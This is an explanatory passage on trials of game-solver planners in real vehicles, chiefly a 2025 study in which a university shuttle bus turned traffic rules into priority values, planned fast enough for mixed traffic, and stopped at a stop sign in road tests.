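Researchers have run game solvers on full-size vehicles in trials, including the Renault Zoé, the Mazda and a university shuttle bus. In *Decision Making in Urban Traffic*, Shu, Ning and colleagues (2025) equipped the bus with a planner that solves a feedback game using repeated quadratic approximations instead of iterated best response.

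The planner converts traffic rules into a number for each road user, from −1 (must give way) to 1 (absolute priority). These numbers change the players' costs and set the accelerations in the initial plans. This is a practical way to reduce mismatches because human drivers know the same rules and are likely to expect the same passing order. In a simulated crossing with a yield sign, the bus used its right of way, whereas with an earlier version of the planner that lacked the rules, it gave way unnecessarily.

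On the road, the bus approached a junction with pedestrians and other vehicles, stopped at the stop sign and then drove on. In simulation, planning usually took less than 30% of the 100 milliseconds available for each plan. Shu and colleagues show that a game solver can be fast enough for a real vehicle in mixed traffic.

None of these three vehicles belonged to a commercial driverless fleet, so the trials do not show whether such fleets use game solvers. A fleet's safety record would not show this either, because a car could yield and merge well using a game solver, a learned forecast or a set of rules.
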